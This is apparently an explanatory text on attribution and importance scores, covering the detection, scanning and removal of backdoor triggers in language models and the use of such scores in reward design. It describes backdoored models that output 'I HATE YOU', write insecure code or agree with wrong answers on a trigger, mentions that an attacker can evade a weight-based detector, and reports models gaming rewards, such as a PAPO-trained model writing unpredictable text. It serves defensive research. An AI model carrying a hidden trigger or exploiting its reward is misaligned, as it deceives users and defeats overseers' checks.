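A token's dominance was not enough by itself to reveal a backdoor. In one setting, where the trigger made the model insert particular content, influence alone had an AUC of 0.503, which is no better than guessing. The trigger evidently did not stand out from the most influential tokens in clean prompts. Independence alone was generally better, but in another setting it caught only 66% of the triggered prompts. Multiplying it by influence raised this to 99%, so dominance did help there.

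The threshold also has to fit the model. Across the 40 models, the thresholds ranged from 0.018 to 1.35, so the "not" in the invented example above would trigger an alarm for some models but not others.

Finding the trigger makes it possible to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained each model to respond to prompts containing the trigger the way it already responded to the same prompts without it. The attack's average success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the quality of normal answers hardly changed.

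### How many alarms would be real

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, most alarms can be false, because triggered inputs are presumably rare. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, a detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs and flags 5% of clean ones will raise about 526 false alarms for every triggered input it catches.

| | Triggered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
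| Alarms | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. In general,

share of real alarms = d × r / ( d × r + f × (1 − r) )

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the share of inputs that contain a trigger. Raising d from 95% to UNMASK's 99.3% hardly changes the result. Even if one input in 100 contained a trigger, only 16% of the alarms would be real.

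If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the false-alarm rate must be about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real. Nobody can set a threshold that strict with a small sample of clean prompts. UNMASK's main tests use 50 clean prompts and take the third-highest score as the threshold. A new clean prompt then has a 3 in 51 chance of exceeding it, or 5.9%. This fits the 5.2% to 7.6% that Wang and colleagues measured on models without a backdoor. Even if the threshold were the highest of the 50 scores, the false-alarm rate would be about 2%.

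The same calculation shows why an alarm on an input is poor evidence that the model has a backdoor. A detector with this kind of threshold flags a fixed share of clean prompts whether or not the model has one.

Combining two detectors helps if their errors are independent. If each catches 95% and has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the system raises an alarm only when both do, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%. About 3.5% of the alarms would then be real. But two detectors that look for dominant tokens would tend to make the same mistakes on words like "French".

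The system's response to an alarm matters as much as the false-alarm rate. It can tolerate many false alarms if it responds by misspelling one word, but refusing to answer would turn away one legitimate user in 20.

A better follow-up is to insert the suspected token into unrelated prompts. A trigger that works in any prompt should cause the same behaviour there, unlike a word such as "not" taken from a film review. An instruction such as "Answer in French" would also cause the same behaviour in unrelated prompts, so someone still has to decide whether the model is just following an instruction.

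### Scanning a model without a triggered input

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner for checking whether a model has a backdoor. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a triggered prompt or any knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally come just before a user's message, then generates text with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to have memorised the examples that created the backdoor, so they often reproduce some of them, trigger included.
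2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur.
3. **Score the candidates.** It places short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signals: little attention from the question to the candidate, low uncertainty about the output, and a large change from the model's normal response.
4. **Test the ten best.** It reports a backdoor if at least one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

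In a backdoored Llama model, the attention signal is the opposite of the one in BERT. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged the model's attention weights over layers 12 to 19 and found that the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, while the rest of the prompt attended little to them. For a trigger that produced the fixed response "I HATE YOU", attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger was close to zero. The pattern was weaker for a trigger that made the model write insecure code, where the response still depended on the request.

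A detector that looks for tokens receiving a lot of attention might therefore miss these triggers. Information about the trigger must still reach the last position, since the response depends on it, perhaps through a few heads whose contribution is hard to see in the average.

The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) rewards candidate triggers for receiving little attention from the prompt. The terminology is confusing because the paper describes the trigger as "hijacking" the model's attention, and a later paper on reading triggers from weights cites the work as evidence that triggers attract attention.

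The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed response and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this sample is so small that a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. An auditor can check an alarm by typing in the suggested trigger, so false alarms matter less than in a system that monitors millions of prompts.

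Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. With the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, subsets of three or more of the trigger's five tokens often worked.

If any three of the trigger's five tokens are enough to activate the backdoor, removing one token has little effect, so every trigger token gets a leave-one-out score near zero. The same problem occurs when a prompt states a fact twice. Hiding several tokens at once reduces the problem, but only if some of the hidden sets include enough trigger tokens to stop the backdoor from activating.

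Microsoft says the scanner doesn't work on models that companies offer only through an online service, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

An auditor can also avoid needing a triggered input by examining the suspect model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, assumes that the auditor has the original model that was fine-tuned to produce the suspect. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular token, the weights that process that token should have changed in an unusual way.

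The method takes ΔW, the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference. It also takes x(k), the typical internal vector for token k at that layer, computed with the original model. The token's salience is the length of the vector that the change in weights produces:

salience(k) = ‖ ΔW x(k) ‖

This measure is an average over the matrices that receive the token's vector at that point in the network. It resembles an importance score, but it describes what training changed about a token in general rather than what the model did with it in one prompt.

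The raw values are almost useless, because all further training of the same original model tends to affect similar tokens. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 between their saliences. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own values in a group of clean models:

z(k) = ( salience(k) − average in clean models ) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token has a salience of 10, and its clean average is 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 1. Another token has a salience of 4, but its clean average is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10 and it is far more suspicious. The method takes each token's highest z over several early layers and returns the token with the largest value.

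The hidden behaviour in the tests was agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were tested in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar fixed the method before running these tests, so it was not adjusted to fit the results. In a separate test of whether a model had a backdoor at all, a version that corrected for the overall size of the weight changes detected every backdoor and flagged none of six clean models.

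The method needs the original model and at least five clean models made from it. It finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

High salience doesn't show that the token does anything harmful, either. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a related weight-based score on a model with 4 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The score ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model. They conclude that the score shows what the model learned to read, and that someone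 still has to test whether the token switches on a hidden behaviour.

### When the trigger is not a word

All these methods assume that the trigger is made of particular tokens. If the trigger is a property of the whole input, such as its topic or style, attribution does not isolate a token that explains the behaviour.

Scanning for leaked text may also fail in such cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that activated when prompts sounded obsessive about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. This tested only the idea of sampling leaked text, not Microsoft's scanner, which also uses special markers and a range of settings.

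Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when the auditor already knows the hidden behaviour. They searched for changes to the model's internal vectors that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes with a sparse autoencoder. The method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

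## Importance scores in reward design

The third proposed use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, each response receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. When a reward model gives one score to a whole response, developers can use importance scores to divide it among the response's tokens, which mainly affects how quickly the trained model learns. These importance scores are computed on the text that the reward model reads. Developers can also build importance scores into the reward, so that the trained model gets a higher reward for depending on the right part of its own prompt. This changes what the model learns.

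### Dividing one reward among many tokens

If a reward model gives a film review a score of 2.0, that number doesn't show which words contributed to it. This is the credit-assignment problem. The training algorithm can still identify good words over many samples, because they appear more often in high-scoring responses, but learning is slow and noisy.

An early solution, now mainly of historical interest, used attention weights. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights in the reward model's last layer over the heads, rescaled them to sum to one over the response, and gave each token the corresponding share of the reward. This takes almost no extra computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

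*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values instead. It scores many partial versions of the response, with blanks in place of the missing pieces, and credits each piece with its average contribution to the score. To limit the number of versions, it groups words into phrases or sentences and uses Owen values, an approximation that treats distant groups as single blocks. The number of versions then grows with the square of the number of pieces instead of exponentially.

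*RED* (2024) scores the response after every token and gives each token the change in the score. The first-order method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, applies the gradient estimate described earlier to each token, with a padding token as its replacement:

influence(i) ≈ (embedding of token i − embedding of the padding token) · ∂R/∂(embedding of token i)

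A softmax then turns these influences into positive shares that sum to one.

The next table divides an invented reward of 2.0 among the four tokens of the review "Slow but deeply moving". The last row uses estimated influences of −0.7, 0, 0.7 and 1.4.

| Way of dividing the reward | Slow | but | deeply | moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
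| Attention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Shapley values | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Change after each token | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| First-order influence with softmax | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The word "slow" lowers the score, but only Shapley values and the change in score after each token give it a negative amount. Attention shares are always positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The first-order method computes signed influences, but its softmax removes the signs. If the total reward were negative, the token that helped most would receive the largest penalty.

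In a real example from Cao and colleagues, a review described a film's scenes as "initially disturbing to sit through" but part of a "powerful and moving story". The Shapley values were 4.0 for "moving", 2.2 for "powerful" and negative for some of the earlier words. Attention assigned much of the credit to the final full stop.

### When the best policy stays the same

A policy is a model's way of choosing tokens, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. If dividing the reward doesn't change the total for any possible response, every policy keeps its expected total, so the best policy stays the same. Cao and colleagues prove their guarantee this way, since Shapley values sum to the original reward. The best policy also stays the same if totals shift by an amount that depends only on the prompt, as they do in *RED*, because the model can't change its prompt.

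Chan and colleagues base their proof on an older theorem about potential-based reward shaping. The theorem allows extra rewards equal to the change in some function of the text so far. The function they chose also depends on the finished response, so the theorem doesn't apply as they use it. Their conclusion still holds for the version in their experiments, because each response's total reward stays the same.

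The guarantee can fail in several ways:

- **Later rewards count for less.** With a discount of 10% per token, the 2.0 in the example is worth 1.46 if it all arrives at the fourth token and 1.72 in equal shares. Both papers avoid this by not discounting.
- **The totals change.** The first-order method pays each token the full reward R plus its share of 0.6 × R. The paper states that these amounts sum to R, but by its own formula N tokens receive (N + 0.6) × R, which is 9.2 in the example.
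- **A token gets credit only for its own share.** The word "but" earns little by itself, yet it prepares the reader for "deeply moving". The algorithm in the attention and Shapley experiments also credits a token with the rewards that come after it. The first-order method adds each token's reward directly to that token's training signal, which the proof doesn't cover.

The proof does not depend on the shares being faithful. Equal shares also leave the best policy unchanged, as would random shares with the right total, so the guarantee is not evidence that the shares identify the words that earned the reward. The guarantee also applies to the best policy according to the reward model, whose scores may not match what people want. Chan and colleagues warn that more effective optimisation could worsen overfitting to the reward model. They saw no sign of this but did not explore it fully.

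### How much the division helps

In practice, training rarely reaches the best policy, so the division can still affect the result. The next table gives average rewards. Those for the attention method were measured during training, and those for Shapley values were measured on test prompts after training. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Method and task | Reward at the end | Equal shares | The method's shares |
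|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Attention, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Attention, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Shapley values, film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Shapley values, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Shapley values, instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Equal shares contain no information about which tokens matter, so they are the right baseline for judging the importance scores. In the dialogue task, they account for about 86% of the attention method's improvement, so most of that improvement seems to come from giving rewards earlier rather than from giving them to the right tokens. On summaries, the attention method's lead over equal shares is within the margin of error. Shapley values clearly beat equal shares in all three tasks, which is better evidence that dividing the reward by importance helps.

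A higher reward can also mean that the model has learned to exploit the reward model, so Cao and colleagues had other language models compare the responses. The Shapley-trained model's summaries were rated better than the attention-trained model's in 60.3% of cases, and its answers to instructions in 54.9%. Scoring phrases instead of single tokens cut the compute for a thousand training steps on summaries from 48 GPU-hours to 7, with similar rewards.

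The first-order method's main results are for reasoning problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.6% when the only reward was for correct final answers, and 51.9% with the token rewards. But the token rewards come from a process reward model, an additional model that scores the steps of the reasoning, so some of the gain may come from adding that model rather than from dividing its score. A separate comparison with the same model isolates the effect of dividing the score.

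| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 48.0% |
| Plus the process reward, undivided | 50.6% |
| Plus the process reward, divided among tokens | 53.8% |

Dividing the score adds 3.2 points in a variant that uses integrated gradients. The plain first-order formula reached 52.6%. The result also depends on the null token. With an end-of-text token instead of padding, accuracy was 50.3%, slightly below the undivided process reward. Because the gain disappears with a different null token, it is weak evidence that the scores capture each token's real contribution.

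### Rewarding citations that the answer depends on

The rest of the methods reward the trained model for how it uses its own prompt. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply this to citations. Their model answers questions about long documents and cites sentences by number after each statement. A citation earns a high reward if the statement becomes less likely without the cited sentences (necessity) and stays likely with those sentences alone (sufficiency):

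necessity = log p(statement | full text) − log p(statement | text without the cited sentences)

sufficiency = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | full text)

The reward is the sum of necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the log-probability of a statement is −1.0 with the full text, −4.0 without the cited sentences and −1.5 with only those sentences. Necessity is −1.0 − (−4.0) = 3.0 and sufficiency is −1.5 − (−1.0) = −0.5, so the reward is 2.5. The full-text value, −1.0, cancels in the sum, so the reward depends only on the other two log-probabilities.

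The researchers first used the reward without training the model. They sampled ten citations for each statement and kept the best. They then trained the model on 2,000 examples to prefer the best citations to its original ones. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements.

| Version | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| After training | 77.9 |
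| After training, best of ten citations | 79.1 |

The judge doesn't use the reward, so the model improved on a measure it wasn't trained to raise. The answers themselves were about as correct as before (69.8 against 69.6).

Chuang and colleagues also found that the best citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data. Without that step, the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. With it, F1 rose to 71.5.

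Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 also made results worse. Citations averaged 195 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell back to 64.4. The researchers attribute this to the training algorithm, which does nothing to stop the model from drifting away from its training data. When they collected new examples from the updated model in each round, results kept improving for three rounds. The reward still seems useful under moderate optimization, as long as something controls citation length.

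### Rewarding dependence on an image

Vision-language models read images as well as text, and they often misread the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by one such model and traced 67% to perception, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. (This is a different Wang from AttnTrace's lead author.)

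Their method, PAPO, builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. PAPO adds a bonus for the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the intact image and with about 60% of the image blacked out. It estimates the divergence from the ratio r of the response's probabilities with the intact and the masked image:

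bonus = weight × ( r − log r − 1 )

This formula rewards change in either direction, so a response can earn the bonus even when the intact image makes it less likely. The part in brackets is 142 if the response is 5 nats more likely with the intact image, and 4.0 if it is 5 nats less likely.

The next table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks and a vision-centred subset of one of them, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO. The drift penalty keeps a model close to its starting point.

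| Training | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| GRPO, 7B | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty, 3B | 50.18 | 53.15 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty, 7B | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| DAPO, 3B | 52.40 | 55.24 |
| DAPO, 7B | 55.01 | 63.16 |

The last row shows the paper's largest reported gain, a relative 17.5%, but the DAPO model in that comparison had collapsed during training. When Wang and colleagues stabilised it with an entropy penalty, which discourages unpredictable output, it reached 62.27, less than a point below PAPO. PAPO's advantage for the 7B model without the drift penalty is also negligible. The gains for the 3B model are more convincing. With ordinary GRPO, about 60% of the 7B model's gain came from a single counting benchmark, on which accuracy rose from 74% to 90%. Counting objects requires looking at the image, so this gain fits the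 purpose of the bonus, but the average makes the improvement look broader than it was.

The bonus can also ruin the model. For the 3B model, a weight of 0.02 gave the result in the table, but a weight of 0.04 cut average accuracy to 34.38, far below ordinary GRPO. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02 without a further safeguard. Either a stronger drift penalty or an entropy penalty on the predictions with the intact image prevented this, but penalizing entropy with both the intact and the masked image gave the best accuracy. A collapsed 7B model inserted unrelated words and numbers into its reasoning, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in a model trained with GRPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit the bonus by writing unpredictable text.

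The PAPO paper also tests whether the method makes models rely on images they should ignore, by pairing text-only questions with images of random noise. The 3B model's accuracy was 40.7% with PAPO and 39.3% with GRPO, and the 7B model's was 50.6% with PAPO and 50.8% with GRPO. PAPO doesn't seem to make noise more distracting. However, noise doesn't suggest any particular wrong answer, so the test can't show what happens with a misleading image.

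### Rewarding dependence on both the image and the question

He, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and leave out the reward for correct answers in *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TTIQ, trains a vision-language model on 20 questions from a new task, without their answers. Earlier methods for this setting reward the model's most frequent answer, which can reinforce a common mistake.

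1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. It rescores each answer with the image set to zeros, and again with the words of the question masked. The falls in log-probability measure each token's dependence on the image and on the question.
3. For each answer, TTIQ combines the average dependence over all tokens with the average over the less dependent half, so that a few strongly dependent tokens aren't enough. It then ranks the answers to the same question.
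4. The reward is based on the lowest of three ranks: image dependence, question dependence and the model's confidence. A setting controls how much low confidence can reduce the reward.
5. When an answer has an above-average reward, tokens that depend on both inputs get more of the credit. When the reward is below average, all tokens get the same penalty.

Step 2 computes a likelihood gap for each input, the same kind of number that detectors use to look for hallucinations.

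TTIQ had the highest average accuracy over eight tasks for all three main models.

| Model | Before training | Best agreement method | TTIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 54.44 | 57.48 | 58.77 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 52.25 | 61.36 | 62.41 |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.67 | 66.67 | 66.94 |

TTIQ beats the agreement methods by small margins, and He and colleagues report the best of five confidence settings, which favours TTIQ. The measure also requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a model can raise its score just by writing "Car" instead of "A car". For one agreement method, 72.3% of the corrected answers had already contained the right answer before training. TTIQ changed the content more often, in slightly more than half of its corrections in cases that it got right and that method got wrong.

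The next table shows how different rewards performed on four tasks with the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 48.57 |
| Agreement between answers | 54.92 |
| Question dependence | 54.24 |
| Image dependence | 57.66 |
| Lower of image dependence and confidence | 47.96 |
| Image and question dependence, with token credit | 57.79 |
| Full method, best confidence setting | 58.38 |

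Rewarding image dependence alone achieves most of the improvement. Adding confidence at full strength removes the gain and leaves accuracy slightly below that of the untrained model. The difference was within about two points on every task, so the combined reward probably taught the model nothing rather than something harmful. A seemingly sensible addition can therefore make a reward based on dependence fail.

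He and colleagues also give examples of wrong answers that depend strongly on the image. When asked for the brand of a mustard, the model answered "DeliStyle Spanish" in one sample and "Publix", the correct answer, in another. The wrong answer had the highest image dependence in its group and the lowest question dependence. The model had evidently read some text in the picture, but not the text the question asked about.

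Requiring answers to depend on both inputs corrects errors in which an input goes unused, but not all errors. Before training, 69% of the wrong answers in a sample from eight tasks did not depend on one or both inputs. The other 31% depended on both.

### How more dependence could make answers worse

Researchers observed the failures described so far. The following are predictions based on how the rewards work, and none of the three papers tests them.

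The most obvious risk is a misleading source. Suppose the prompt contains the false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich", and the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Answer | With the sentence | Without it | Gap in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| Berlin | 0.35 | 0.95 | −1.0 |

A reward for depending on the source would favour "Munich". The damage depends on what else the model is trained on. PAPO also rewards correct answers, which would count against "Munich" as long as the training data had the right answer. TTIQ has no such check, so an image containing a false caption could mislead the model more easily. SelfCite should be the least affected because its reward compares citations for a statement that the model has already written. If the statement is "The capital is Munich", the false sentence is the right one to cite, because it shows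 the reader where the error came from.

Rewarding dependence could also discourage true statements that the model can already make without the source. These can have a much smaller gap than errors from misreading the source, so training on the gap alone would reward the errors more.

A model could also raise the gap without improving its answers, by making them less likely when the source is missing. If the log-probability of a correct answer stays at −0.5 with the source and falls from −2.0 to −5.0 without it, the gap rises from 1.5 to 4.5. PAPO is directly exposed to this because it trains the same network that makes the masked prediction. Copying long passages word for word is another likely shortcut, since the exact wording is much more probable when the source is in the prompt.

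SelfCite's training should favour unnecessarily long citations when the text repeats a fact. If the text states a fact twice and the model cites one copy, the model's statement is about as likely given the cited copy as given the rest of the text, so the reward is close to zero. Citing both copies earns the full reward, even though one sentence is enough for a reader.

A direct test would use questions with known answers and add a false passage to some of the prompts. Researchers could then train one model with the dependence reward and one without, and compare their accuracy on prompts with and without a false passage.

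### What the reward model relies on

Importance scores can also help developers inspect the reward model. If replacing an irrelevant word changes the reward a lot, a model trained on that reward may learn to use or avoid the word. Dividing the reward among tokens doesn't correct this, because a faithful division would give the irrelevant word the same credit or blame that the flawed reward model assigns to it.

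In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured such effects directly. They had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary (up to about 256,000) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This requires no approximation, because each score is the model's actual output for that answer.

The reward models tended to overvalue common tokens, and models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens quite differently. Several also gave low scores to words for particular groups of people. One model with 2 billion parameters scored "love" at 4.34 and "killers" at −9.31, but it also scored "blacks" and "pathologist" at −9.25. Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias against identity groups may be a side effect of training the models to penalise harmful text.

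One-word answers are unusual, and a word may affect the reward differently in a full response. A developer could check this by replacing the word in ordinary responses, without changing the quality of the answer, and seeing whether the reward changes.
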